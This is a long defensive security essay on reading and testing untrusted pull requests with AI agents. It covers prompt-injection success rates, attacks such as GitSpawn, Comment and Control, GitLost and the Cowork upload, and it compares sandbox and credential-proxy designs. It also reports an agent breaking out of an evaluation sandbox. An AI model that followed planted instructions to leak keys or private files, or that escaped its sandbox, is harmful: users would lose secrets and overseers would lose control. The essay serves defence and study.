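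Related flaws do work through a clone. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that when Cursor opened a project on Windows, it ran a program named Git if the project's folder contained one. The firm Mindgard had told Cursor about the flaw seven months earlier, and Cursor still had not fixed it. A contributor can also place a second, bare repository inside the first. Git treats the second repository's settings file as an ordinary project file, so a clone copies it, and Git may apply those settings if someone runs a command in that subfolder.

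Code editors had the same problem, which Microsoft's VS Code solved in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's approach of removing the dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git has to repeat the precaution, and a paid review command added after the first fix did not remove all of these settings. Anthropic had fixed the original flaw in November 2025, but Manifold found the same behaviour again in a version from June 2026. When paddo tested a build from early September, the planted command no longer ran at startup, but it did run when paddo called Git directly in the same folder.

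grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, from a company that sells protection for agents, compares two possible defences. Git has had an optional setting since 2022 that makes it refuse repositories hidden inside other projects. It did not stop the GitSpawn attack, because the hostile settings were in the main repository. Blanking the dangerous setting on each call did stop it. An automated system needs both, since each covers a route that the other leaves open. More simply, it can make its own clone and discard any .git folder that a stranger supplies.

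### How often prompt injection succeeds

A reader with none of these faults still passes the contributor's text to a model. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. When the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each to earlier results, the success rate was 5 to 6%.

Newer models appear to do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) quotes rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario.

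An attack success rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a tightly restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A code reader with few tools is closer to the coding environment, but a project can find its own rate only by attacking its own reader. The choice of model also matters. Small, fast models are tempting for sorting thousands of submissions cheaply, but some of the attacks Nakibly and Babo collected worked on a model of this kind.

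If each injection succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 0.1%, the results are:

| Injections sent | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The measured 5 to 6% for 100 attempts is below the 9.5% in the table. The gap could come from rounding, since a true rate of 0.06% would give just under 6%. Or every attempt may fail in some test scenarios while others are weak.

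The first column counts attacks, and most submissions are harmless. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden injection per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a project that received 10,000 items a week would get one about every six years, and could expect to wait thousands of years for one to succeed. But that average leaves out injections written in plain view, and attackers don't choose projects at random. If each of the 475 pull requests in the campaign that Wiz described had carried an injection with a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have been about 38%.

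An attacker also doesn't have to make all the attempts in public. The workflow files of an open-source project often show which model it uses and what instructions the model receives. Anyone can copy those instructions, pay for access to the same model, and test injections in private until one works. The project then receives a single pull request, whose chance of success is much higher than the single-attempt rate. Limits on how many pull requests a newcomer may open don't prevent this. If 12 attackers each had the 5 to 6% chance that Anthropic measured for 100 attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be about half.

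Rates this low are good enough for a system in which a successful injection can only cause a wrong verdict, but too high for one that holds valuable secrets. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes a 2026 attack that researcher Aonan Guan calls "Comment and Control". Instructions in pull request titles and comments led three widely used agents, including Anthropic's security reviewer, to reveal keys and tokens from the CI system. The attacker needed no server to receive them because the agents could post them in a GitHub comment.

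All these figures are for attacks in text the model was given to work on. Models resist attacks much less when they arrive as instructions from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction files that agents load from a project fall somewhere between material to work on and instructions from the user. An agent that accepts these files from a pull request gives the contributor's words more authority than they would have in a code comment.

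### Requirements for a safe reader

A reader should take no configuration from the submission, including instruction files for its model and settings for its tools. The drawback is small. For example, if a pull request changes the style rules, the reader will apply the old ones until someone merges the change. Some tools cannot ignore the configuration they find, or can do so only through a list of exceptions like Qodo's. A project should treat such tools as running untrusted code, and use them only where it would be willing to run the contributor's tests.

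The agent that reads contributed code should hold no credential that can change anything. CodeRabbit's reviewer needed to fetch code and post comments, but the key on its server could also be used to rewrite every customer's code on GitHub. A separate program can fetch the text beforehand and post the result afterwards, so the agent needs no GitHub token. Even a read-only token is a risk if it covers private repositories, because their contents could end up in a public comment.

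The model's API key is harder to remove, because a reader that uses a commercial model has to connect to it. The project can run parsers and style checkers on the files in a sandbox with no keys or network connection, and have a small program outside the sandbox send the resulting text to the model. Anthropic made a similar division in Cowork, its agent for office work, when it moved the part that calls the model out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. Anthropic judged that the move had little effect on security.

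The model should have no tool that can execute anything, which rules out a command line, a package installer and a test runner. Removing these tools is not enough, because in the GitSpawn flaws the agent's own software started the program. A general-purpose coding agent opened inside a checkout is therefore a poor choice of reader, however strict its permissions. A plain program that sends text to a model doesn't open a project and has no startup routine for a contributor to exploit. It can still let the model search the code and request more files, as the review agents in SEVRA-Bench did.

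The findings should come back in a fixed format, because free text can leak secrets, as it did in Guan's attack, or pass instructions to the next agent. Anthropic recommends having a subordinate agent read untrusted material and return structured facts, but warns that the main agent may trust those facts too much because they came from a fellow agent. If the subordinate agent explains its reasons in prose, they should go to a person and never into the next agent's instructions. A fixed format does not prevent a forged verdict, since "no problem found" is always a permitted answer.

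Finally, the reader itself should run in a sandbox, because any of these precautions may fail. A parser can have a bug, and an update can make a harmless tool start loading plug-ins. Amiet's advice for CodeRabbit applies to readers in general. The sandbox should give the tools only the files they need, pass them no environment variables, and block network traffic they don't require.

The earlier point that a project can go on reading without a sandbox holds only if the reader is a simple program that treats every file as text and meets the other requirements, because the sandbox is then a second line of defence. For a tool like RuboCop, the sandbox is the only protection once the tool accepts the contributor's configuration. A project without a sandbox should therefore leave that tool out and list its checks as not done.

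## The case for running it with no network and no credentials

When a project has to run a contributor's code, a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials makes the run nearly worthless to an attacker, because the code has no secrets to steal and no way to send any out. This protection works even if every reviewer, human or AI, missed the attack.

### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in his 1973 paper "A Note on the Confinement Problem". A customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants the program to do its work without leaking the data. Lampson listed the ways it could leak. The program could save the data in a file that its author can open later, send it to another program, or hide it in legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It could also use a covert channel,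 a route that nobody designed to carry information. For example, it could alternate between heavy computing and idling, and another program on the same machine could decode the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program can't call on any other program. He considered this impractical because most programs need services from others, but many test suites need only files, memory and processor time to produce a list of passes and failures.

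Testing a public project also avoids the hardest part of Lampson's problem, in which the program can't do its job without the confidential data. An open-source project's code is already public, and its tests seldom need a secret. If the sandbox contains no secrets, the project doesn't have to find and close every covert channel, because there is nothing confidential to leak. If the code under test is itself confidential, as with a private repository or an unpublished security fix, the project has to rely on blocking the routes out of the sandbox.

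### What an attacker gains from a network connection or a credential

| Network | Credentials | What malicious code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Steal a credential and send it out for use elsewhere, as happened at Trivy |
| Yes | No | Attack other computers, download more code, mine cryptocurrency, or send out private source code |
| No | Yes | Use a credential on the spot, for example to sign a malicious file, or hide it in the test output |
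| No | No | Fake the test results, waste computing time, or attack the sandbox itself |

Code that starts without credentials may still be able to obtain them if it has network access. Many cloud providers have a metadata address, a fixed local address from which programs on a rented machine can request information about that machine. This information can include temporary credentials for the project's cloud account.

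Credentials are risky even without a network connection, because a test run always produces output that can contain them. Anyone with a GitHub account can read the CI logs of a public project. GitHub masks stored secrets in logs, but the masking can fail if a program first rewrites the secret in another form.

A stronger sandbox doesn't by itself protect credentials or restrict network access. As Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out, an agent inside a container or microVM still holds every key someone gave it. Geiger (2026), in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, explains that a virtual machine contains attacks on the operating system but doesn't filter network traffic, while a network filter doesn't stop those attacks.

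File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any sensitive file it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Anthropic's credential-theft exercise

In a February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The agent had both a network connection and access to the credentials. The researcher's message looked like a colleague's request for help, and the attached prompt read like a routine list of setup steps, but one step told the agent to read the credentials file and send its contents to an outside server. Because the user had entered the prompt, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would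 have done the same.

Anthropic concludes that only limits in the agent's environment can stop such an attack. If the agent had been unable to read the file, it would have had nothing to send. A network block would have stopped the request whatever the agent's reason for making it. The exercise measured only runs without these limits, so the conclusion is an inference from how they work, but it's hard to dispute.

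The 96% success rate doesn't apply directly to malicious pull requests, since these instructions came from the user. But once a malicious test script starts, it runs the attacker's code without the attacker having to persuade a model.

### Routes out that are easy to miss

A project can block every ordinary connection and still let data out through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. When a computer looks up a name, the request can travel through several servers to one that the name's owner controls. The owner can then read whatever the requesting program put in the name, including pieces of a stolen token. Administrators often leave lookups open because much software needs them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had left name lookups open in one of its sandboxes. A sealed sandbox must therefore have no access to any DNS server, including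 one on the host (the machine that runs the sandbox).

Programs on the same machine can also communicate through sockets, some of which appear as files. The most dangerous is the control socket of Docker, the container software, because a program that can use it can make Docker start a container with the host's entire disk attached. A project that shares this socket with a sandbox so that tests can start containers gives the contributor's code control of the host.

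An agent that runs inside the sandbox may also need a connection to its model. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Macs with a switch that blocks outgoing traffic but leaves Anthropic's API reachable. Claude Code runs inside the sandbox and would stop working without that connection.

The alternative is to keep the agent outside the sandbox and run only its commands inside. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes of this arrangement for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and internet hosts the user allows. When the code comes from a stranger, the user can allow no hosts.

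An agent outside the sandbox must not be able to run commands outside it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead it to run something without them. The first version of Cowork put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. An AI-operated project can get much the same protection by giving the outer agent only one tool for running code, which always uses the sandbox.

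### Where each technology sets the boundary

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four general-purpose agents and found that each enforced its file restrictions at the same privilege level at which it processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text processing may therefore be able to switch off the restrictions. Operating systems solved this problem with a kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and the network. Ordinary programs can reach these only through system calls, which are requests that the kernel can reject.

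Linux has several tools for restricting a program:

- **Namespaces** give a program its own view of the system. A program in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside, and one in a new file namespace sees only the folders that someone attached.
- **Seccomp** blocks chosen system calls, which keeps the program away from parts of the kernel it doesn't need.
- **Landlock** lets a program without administrator rights give up access to all but a few files and network ports. Its network rules cover only TCP, the protocol behind most connections. Name lookups usually travel by UDP, so a sandbox that relied on Landlock alone would leave them open.

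Bubblewrap is a small program that builds sandboxes from namespaces. Seatbelt, the Mac equivalent, has the kernel enforce a written policy. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses one or the other, depending on the operating system. A container, such as one made with Docker, combines namespaces with limits on memory and processor use, and packages the program with the files it needs.

All of these share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let the code escape. Docker, which now sells microVM sandboxes for agents, argues that a shared kernel was acceptable when developers ran software they wrote themselves and the main danger was bugs.

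gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. The substitute handles most system calls itself and makes a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A microVM goes further and gives the program a complete kernel of its own, running on virtual hardware. To reach the host, an attacker has to breach the virtual machine monitor, the program that provides that hardware. Firecracker, the monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, has a second barrier. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies*, a component called the jailer confines the monitor itself with namespaces and resource limits.

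The stronger boundaries take longer to start. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, timed a command that only prints a line of text. It took about 6 milliseconds in their sandbox, which uses Landlock and seccomp, 5 more than with no sandbox. Docker took 44 times as long as their sandbox, roughly a quarter of a second. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* gives start times of about 90 milliseconds for one container service and 150 for Firecracker. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* puts a microVM's memory use at 50 to 100 megabytes.

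gVisor's main cost comes after it starts. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, traced its overheads to network traffic, opening files and system calls, as well as start-up and memory. The figures in the table come from different machines, so small differences between them mean little.

| Technology | What enforces the limits | What would breach it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
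| Landlock with seccomp | The host's kernel | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | About 5 ms per start |
| Bubblewrap, Seatbelt | The host's kernel | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | About 30 ms for bubblewrap, by Wang and Zheng's estimate |
| Container | The host's kernel | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | About 90 to 260 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel | A flaw in gVisor, then one in the host's kernel | About 200 ms, by Wang and Zheng's estimate, and slower system calls |
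| MicroVM | Virtual hardware | A flaw in the virtual machine monitor | About 150 ms, and 50 to 100 MB of memory |

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server. They counted how many different system calls reached the host while a sandboxed program loaded large Python libraries. They also ran 28 checks for details that identify the host, such as disk serial numbers.

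| Product | Type | Different system calls reaching the host | Identifying details exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | microVM | 8 | 1 |
| e2b | microVM | 13 | 0 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 25 | 0 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 |

Fewer system calls leave an attacker less kernel code to search for flaws, though the count doesn't show how many flaws that code has. Malicious code can use the identifying details to recognise a project's test machine and do nothing harmful there.

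The results differ clearly between sandbox types, but a product's settings can undo the advantage of its type. Daytona ran its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual seccomp filter, so a carefully configured container would be safer than Daytona's. Arrakis let ordinary programs inside the sandbox create their own virtual machines, which gave attackers more kernel code to probe.

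The makers of the software that sandbox products are built on usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, but the products could take much longer to adopt it. By May 2026, arrakis had gone more than 15 months without updating its virtual machine monitor. The self-hosted version of e2b had kept the same default release of Firecracker for 399 days.

A microVM is the best default for code from strangers. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs for hostile code from many parties. The newsletter decodebytes argues for sandboxes that restrict what an agent may do, but says hostile code calls for a virtual machine and suggests applying the restrictions inside it.

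### Testing a Python pull request

Suppose a stranger's pull request changes a Python library whose tests need a dozen outside packages. The sandbox has no network connection, so the project has to fetch the packages first, without running any of them.

Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is a ready-built archive that the installer, pip, unpacks without running the package's code. A source package may run a build script, even if pip is only finding out what else the package needs. Before the test, a trusted program with network access therefore downloads only wheels:

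```
pip download --isolated --require-hashes \
  --only-binary=:all: --dest /job/wheels \
  --requirement /trusted/requirements.lock
```

The list of packages comes from the project's main branch, so the contributor can't add an option that sends pip to another server. `--isolated` makes pip ignore the user's settings and environment variables. `--require-hashes` rejects any file whose hash differs from the one in the list. `--only-binary=:all:` rejects source packages, so pip doesn't run their build scripts. If a package exists only as source, the project can build a wheel from it beforehand in a separate sandbox.

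The test itself then takes five steps:

1. Copy the submission, the wheels and a prepared container image onto a new disk. A repository may contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The copying program must preserve them as links, because following one could copy a secret from the host into the sandbox. Anthropic warns of a similar danger in Cowork, where a link inside a permitted folder could point outside it.
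2. Start a new microVM with that disk and no network device.
3. Run the tests inside it with the command below.
4. Shut the microVM down from outside after a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, even if the tests are still running.
5. Save the log as untrusted text, then delete the microVM and its disk.

```
docker run --rm --network=none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/job/submission,dst=/src,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/job/wheels,dst=/wheels,readonly \
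  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=1g,mode=1777 \
  --env HOME=/tmp \
  --user=1000:1000 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=4g --memory-swap=4g --cpus=2 \
  --pids-limit=256 \
  project-tests sh /opt/run-tests.sh
```

| Option | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| `--rm` | Changed files surviving in the container after the run |
| `--network=none` | All outside connections, including name lookups and requests to the cloud metadata address |
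| `--mount`, used twice | Access to other folders or to Docker's control socket, since the command attaches only these two folders; `readonly` also prevents changes to them |
| `--read-only` and `--tmpfs` | Changes to the container's system files; the tests get 1 GB of temporary space instead |
| `--env HOME=/tmp` | Nothing by itself, but it is the only variable the command passes in, and Docker doesn't copy the others from the surrounding machine |
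| `--user` and `--cap-drop=ALL` | Use of administrator rights inside the container |
| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | Gaining extra rights by starting a program that normally runs as the administrator |
| `--memory`, `--memory-swap` and `--cpus` | Exhausting the machine's memory or processors |
| `--pids-limit` | Starting new processes until the machine stalls |

The script at the end of the command belongs to the project and is part of the container image. It copies the submission to the temporary space, installs the wheels, and starts the tests. It runs pip with the `--no-index` option, which prevents downloads from the package registry. The packages' code may now run, but only inside the sandbox. The command has no time limit of its own because the host enforces one by shutting down the microVM when time runs out, which the contributor's code can't prevent.

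The microVM is a deliberate second barrier around the container. If malicious code escapes the container through a kernel flaw, it controls a virtual machine that has no network device or credentials and will soon be deleted. Stapelberg (2026), in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, gives a similar reason for running coding agents in a virtual machine without personal files, which is that the user can discard the machine and start again if malware gets in.

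The project finishes all downloads before it runs any of the contributor's code, and it never reopens the network to fetch a package that the tests turn out to need. Otherwise, the code could send out information through the packages it requests.

Wang and Zheng describe a simpler alternative, in which a single sandbox has network access while packages install and loses it when the tests begin. Any installation scripts run while the network is open, so this is safe only if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing and can't reach anything worth attacking.

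### Tests that need services or new packages

Many tests that need a database, a web server or another service can still run inside the sandbox. `--network=none` lets programs in the same container connect to each other, so a test can start a database and use it. For an outside service, the project can often substitute a small program that returns recorded replies.

Tests that start containers need their own Docker engine, separate from the host's. Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* describes a product that gives each microVM a private one. The microVM in the Python example could also run its own engine, but the tests would then need more privileges inside it than the command above allows.

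A test that has to log in to a live service can't run in a sandbox with no network or credentials. The project can list the test as not run and run it after the merge, or give the code limited access through an allowlist and a credential proxy. Often only a few tests need a live service, and they don't justify opening the network for the rest.

A pull request that adds or updates a package needs more care, because the contributor chooses part of what the project downloads. The fetching program can read the new package list as data and accept only entries that consist of a package name, an exact version and a fingerprint. It should reject web addresses, folder names and options for pip. A malicious package may still arrive, but it can't run until it is inside the sealed sandbox. The fetching program should hold no credentials unless the packages come from a private registry.

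### Start-up time and effort

Start-up time matters most if an agent creates a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each would be noticeable. A project can avoid most of this delay by running all of a pull request's commands in a single microVM. If each microVM takes 150 milliseconds to start, 200 pull requests a day would add 30 seconds in total. Copying files and installing packages will usually take longer than starting the machine.

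Sandbox users complain more about setup than speed. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 of them (38%) were using a sandbox. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, only four called their sandbox slow. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Prasakis recruited mostly technical people through professional and university networks, and expects sandbox use to be lower outside that group.

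Those complaints come from people who work inside a sandbox all day. An automated test without network access has no personal settings to restore and no network to configure. The project still has to prepare the container image and keep its package list up to date, but it doesn't have to repeat that work for each pull request.

### Flaws in the boundary

No sandbox is certain to hold. In September 2026 TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxing tools, two of them its own, against six types of attack. None blocked everything, though all were better than running an agent with no sandbox. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a sandbox during an evaluation and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Prasakis describes how the agent found and combined several flaws to get past the network controls and reach the internet.

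A microVM with no network device has no network filter for such an agent to defeat, but the agent could still look for a flaw in the virtual machine monitor. The host should therefore hold as little of value as possible. Ideally it only runs tests, stores no publishing credentials and has no access to the project's internal network. An escape would then give the attacker little to steal, though it could expose other pull requests being tested on the same host.

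Strong isolation also makes attacks harder to detect. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. The lack of live monitoring matters less for a test machine that lasts 15 minutes and holds no secrets than for one in which an employee works all day.

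Anthropic's experience also favours the simplest possible design. It reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software in its products have been dependable, but that a network proxy it built itself to enforce an allowlist failed. A sandbox with no network access doesn't need such a proxy.

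## The case for limited network access and credentials held outside

A coding agent whose language model runs on another company's servers can't work in a sandbox with no network access. It also has to read the repository, and it may need to install packages. Many designers of agent sandboxes therefore favour limited access, with a controlled connection for each of these needs. They keep credentials outside the sandbox, where the code inside can't read them.

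### Why designers reject a full seal

Writing for Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) argues that disconnecting a sandbox closes the network route but makes many jobs impractical. An agent may need to clone a repository, install a package, call a model, query a database or upload its result. Tuttle wants each permission to last only as long as it is needed. A job could have access to the package registry during installation, lose it before untrusted code runs, and get a brief connection at the end to deliver its output.

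Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that the limits on an agent have to come from the environment it runs in. An agent is useful because it can compile its code, read the error message, look up what it doesn't know, install what it lacks and try again. If a person had to approve every command, most of that benefit would disappear, and they expect that most developers would end up allowing everything.

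An attacker who takes over an agent can make it leak the key it uses to call its own model, so the key must be hidden from the program that depends on it. The usual solution is a credential proxy, a trusted process outside the sandbox that holds the credential and makes authenticated requests for the sandboxed program. Designers combine it with an allowlist, which names the only destinations the sandbox may contact.

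### GitHub's four containers

GitHub Agentic Workflows turns a maintainer's prose description of a task into a GitHub Actions workflow that an agent carries out. In an ordinary Actions job, every program on the runner can reach the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, explains how the company divided the runner to prevent this.

| Part | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
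| Agent container | No secrets | Runs the agent and its commands |
| Firewall | The allowlist | Blocks and logs connections to unlisted domains |
| API proxy | The key for the model | Adds the key to the agent's model requests |
| Gateway | The GitHub token | Runs the helper program through which the agent reads GitHub |

A call to the model takes three steps:

1. The agent sends its prompt to the API proxy, without a key.
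2. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the model's provider, subject to the firewall's rules.
3. The reply returns through the proxy, which logs details of the exchange.

A package download takes a different route. Suppose the agent runs `pip install`:

1. The installer tries to connect to the Python package registry, and the runner's network rules redirect the connection to the firewall. The setup program gives up its power to change those rules before it starts the agent.
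2. The firewall looks for the registry's domain on the allowlist. If the domain is missing, the connection fails.
3. If the domain is on the list, the installer downloads the package. It needs no credential, because the registry is public.
4. The installer unpacks the package in the agent container. If the package has a build script, the script runs there too.

According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a maintainer can allow a bundle of domains with one word, such as "python" or "node". Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains. The firewall normally checks only the domain, though a maintainer can let it decrypt traffic and restrict access to certain paths. Another setting blocks the network altogether.

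The last step of the download shows a limit of the design. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the API proxy doesn't check which program in the agent container is calling it. A package's build script or a contributor's test could therefore use the model at the project's expense, though it couldn't copy the key.

GitHub also describes a trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers and many other tools, and installing a second set in the container would duplicate work and require more allowlist entries. GitHub therefore gives the agent access to the runner's own files, most of them read-only, and covers selected folders with empty ones. This keeps secrets from the agent only if GitHub has covered every folder that contains one.

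### Misusing a credential without stealing it

In July 2026 the firm Noma Security disclosed an attack on this system, which it named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested, which read incoming issues, replied in public comments, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. A stranger's issue contained instructions for the agent, which used its own tools to fetch a file from a private repository and post it publicly. The attacker therefore needed neither the token nor a connection to an unlisted address.

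Noma considers this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's settings. There is a good case for the second view. GitHub explains in its FAQ that an agent can read other repositories only if the workflow's author supplies a personal access token that covers them, and a workflow that answers public issues seldom needs one. But a small change of wording also got past GitHub's safeguards against such leaks.

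Noma recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and restricting what they can post in public. Either measure would have prevented this leak. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), maintainers have also been able since June to run agents on the token GitHub issues to each job, so they have one fewer long-lived credential to store. To let an agent read other private repositories, a maintainer still has to supply a broader token.

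*Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) explains that a credential proxy stops code from copying a secret and using it elsewhere, but the code can still misuse the secret through the proxy while it runs. The paper recommends very narrow tools. For example, a support agent should have a tool that can look up only the current customer, because an attacker can change a customer number that the agent fills in. By the same reasoning, a triage agent should have a tool that reads one repository, not one that accepts any repository's name.

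### Adding credentials at the firewall

Programs in Vercel's sandboxes need no special tools for authenticated requests, because a firewall on the host, outside the microVM, adds the credential to ordinary requests. When a program contacts a domain that has a credential rule, the firewall decrypts the request, adds or replaces the header that carries the credential, then encrypts the request again and sends it on. The firewall can do this because Vercel creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, which the sandbox trusts to certify websites' identities. Vercel discards the authority when the sandbox stops.

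Vercel's *eve Software Factory*, a template for running a project with agents, runs Git normally in the sandbox but keeps Git's credentials outside it. Cloudflare (2026) added a similar feature to its sandboxes in April.

Unless a maintainer narrows the rule, the firewall attaches the token to every request to that domain, so the sandboxed code can do anything there that the token permits. GitHub's gateway is stricter because it gives the agent a fixed list of operations, such as reading an issue or listing commits.

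Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the product's documentation, shows how easily a maintainer can misjudge the limits:

- A new sandbox has unrestricted internet access until someone sets a policy.
- A rule for one path determines where the firewall adds the credential, not where requests can go. Requests for other paths still reach the domain, without the credential, unless a final rule rejects them.
- The firewall normally checks only the site name that a program gives when it opens an encrypted connection. If the hosting company serves several sites from the same machines, a different one may answer.
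- One example policy protects the credentials for two services but allows traffic to every other domain. A maintainer who copied it would keep the credentials safe but leave the network open.

### Terok and Tracekit Box

Two open-source systems combine these protections in different ways. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok for developers who run agents on their own machines. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that also keeps a signed record of everything that leaves the sandbox.

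| System | Sandbox | How the agent uses a secret | How the agent works on the repository | Unlisted destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Container | Calls a proxy that adds it | Reads through the gateway | Blocked |
| Vercel Sandbox | MicroVM | The firewall adds it to requests | Uses Git, with credentials from the firewall | Blocked once there is an allowlist |
| Terok | Container, or experimentally a microVM | A proxy inserts it | Works on a copy, and a person forwards the changes | The user gets a prompt to allow or deny |
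| Tracekit Box | MicroVM | Sends a placeholder, which a proxy replaces | Works on a copy, and the changes come back as a patch | Blocked unless a person approves within two minutes |

Terok and Tracekit Box give the agent a copy of one repository, so it needs no Git credential while it works. This is the safer arrangement for most repairs. An agent with only a copy of a public repository could not have caused the GitLost leak, because it could not have opened a private one.

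Vyskočil and colleagues report no tests of Terok, so their paper shows that the parts fit together but not how well they resist attack. Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box passed all 13 checks of the complete system in a run on 26 October 2026. For example, it refused a request to a cloud metadata address, and it replaced a placeholder with the real secret in the approved header but blocked the same placeholder in a different header. Each check covers one typical case, and nobody has yet put a capable agent in the box and told it to escape.

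Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd or malformed input to find faults. This uncovered nine faults, six of them in the proxy that controls outgoing traffic. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong website while the signed record named the right one. Ghosh fixed all nine, but they show why a credential proxy is risky to build, since it holds the secrets and has to interpret requests that an attacker may have written.

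### The upload from Cowork

The main objection to allowlists is that they limit where data can go but not what happens to it there. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the problem in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only a few addresses, including Anthropic's API, which the product can't work without.

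The API also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. PromptArmor planted hidden instructions in a document, along with a key to the attacker's account. When a user asked Cowork to work with the document, the agent uploaded one of the user's confidential files to that account. The firewall allowed the upload because the address was on its list. PromptArmor adds that the researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the same flaw in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

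Anthropic concluded that each entry on an allowlist gives access to every function available at that address. Package services can cause the same problem. Ghosh describes a public service for the Go programming language that fetches packages from whatever domain the request names, so an agent could use it to pass data to a domain that isn't on the list. The only remedy Ghosh sees is a shorter list.

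Keeping the user's credentials outside the sandbox did not help, because the attacker supplied their own key. Anthropic fixed this with a new proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and lets a request through only if it carries the token Anthropic issued to that session. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The repair closes this route, but it covers only Anthropic's API, so any other listed service that accepts uploads needs a similar check. It also can't stop an agent from misusing the session's own token, although an upload made with that token would not go to the attacker's account. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Code that gained administrator rights in the machine might therefore be able to disable the proxy. A firewall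 on the host is harder to disable.

Vercel's method can prevent the same attack. According to Ubl and Arora, when the firewall adds a header, it overwrites any header of the same name that the sandboxed code has set, so it would replace an attacker's key with the project's. This works only if the rule covers every request to the domain, since requests that match no rule pass through unchanged. Tracekit Box, as Ghosh describes it, looks for the project's own secrets and their placeholders, so it would not catch a key that belongs to someone else.

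### Separating the agent from the contributor's code

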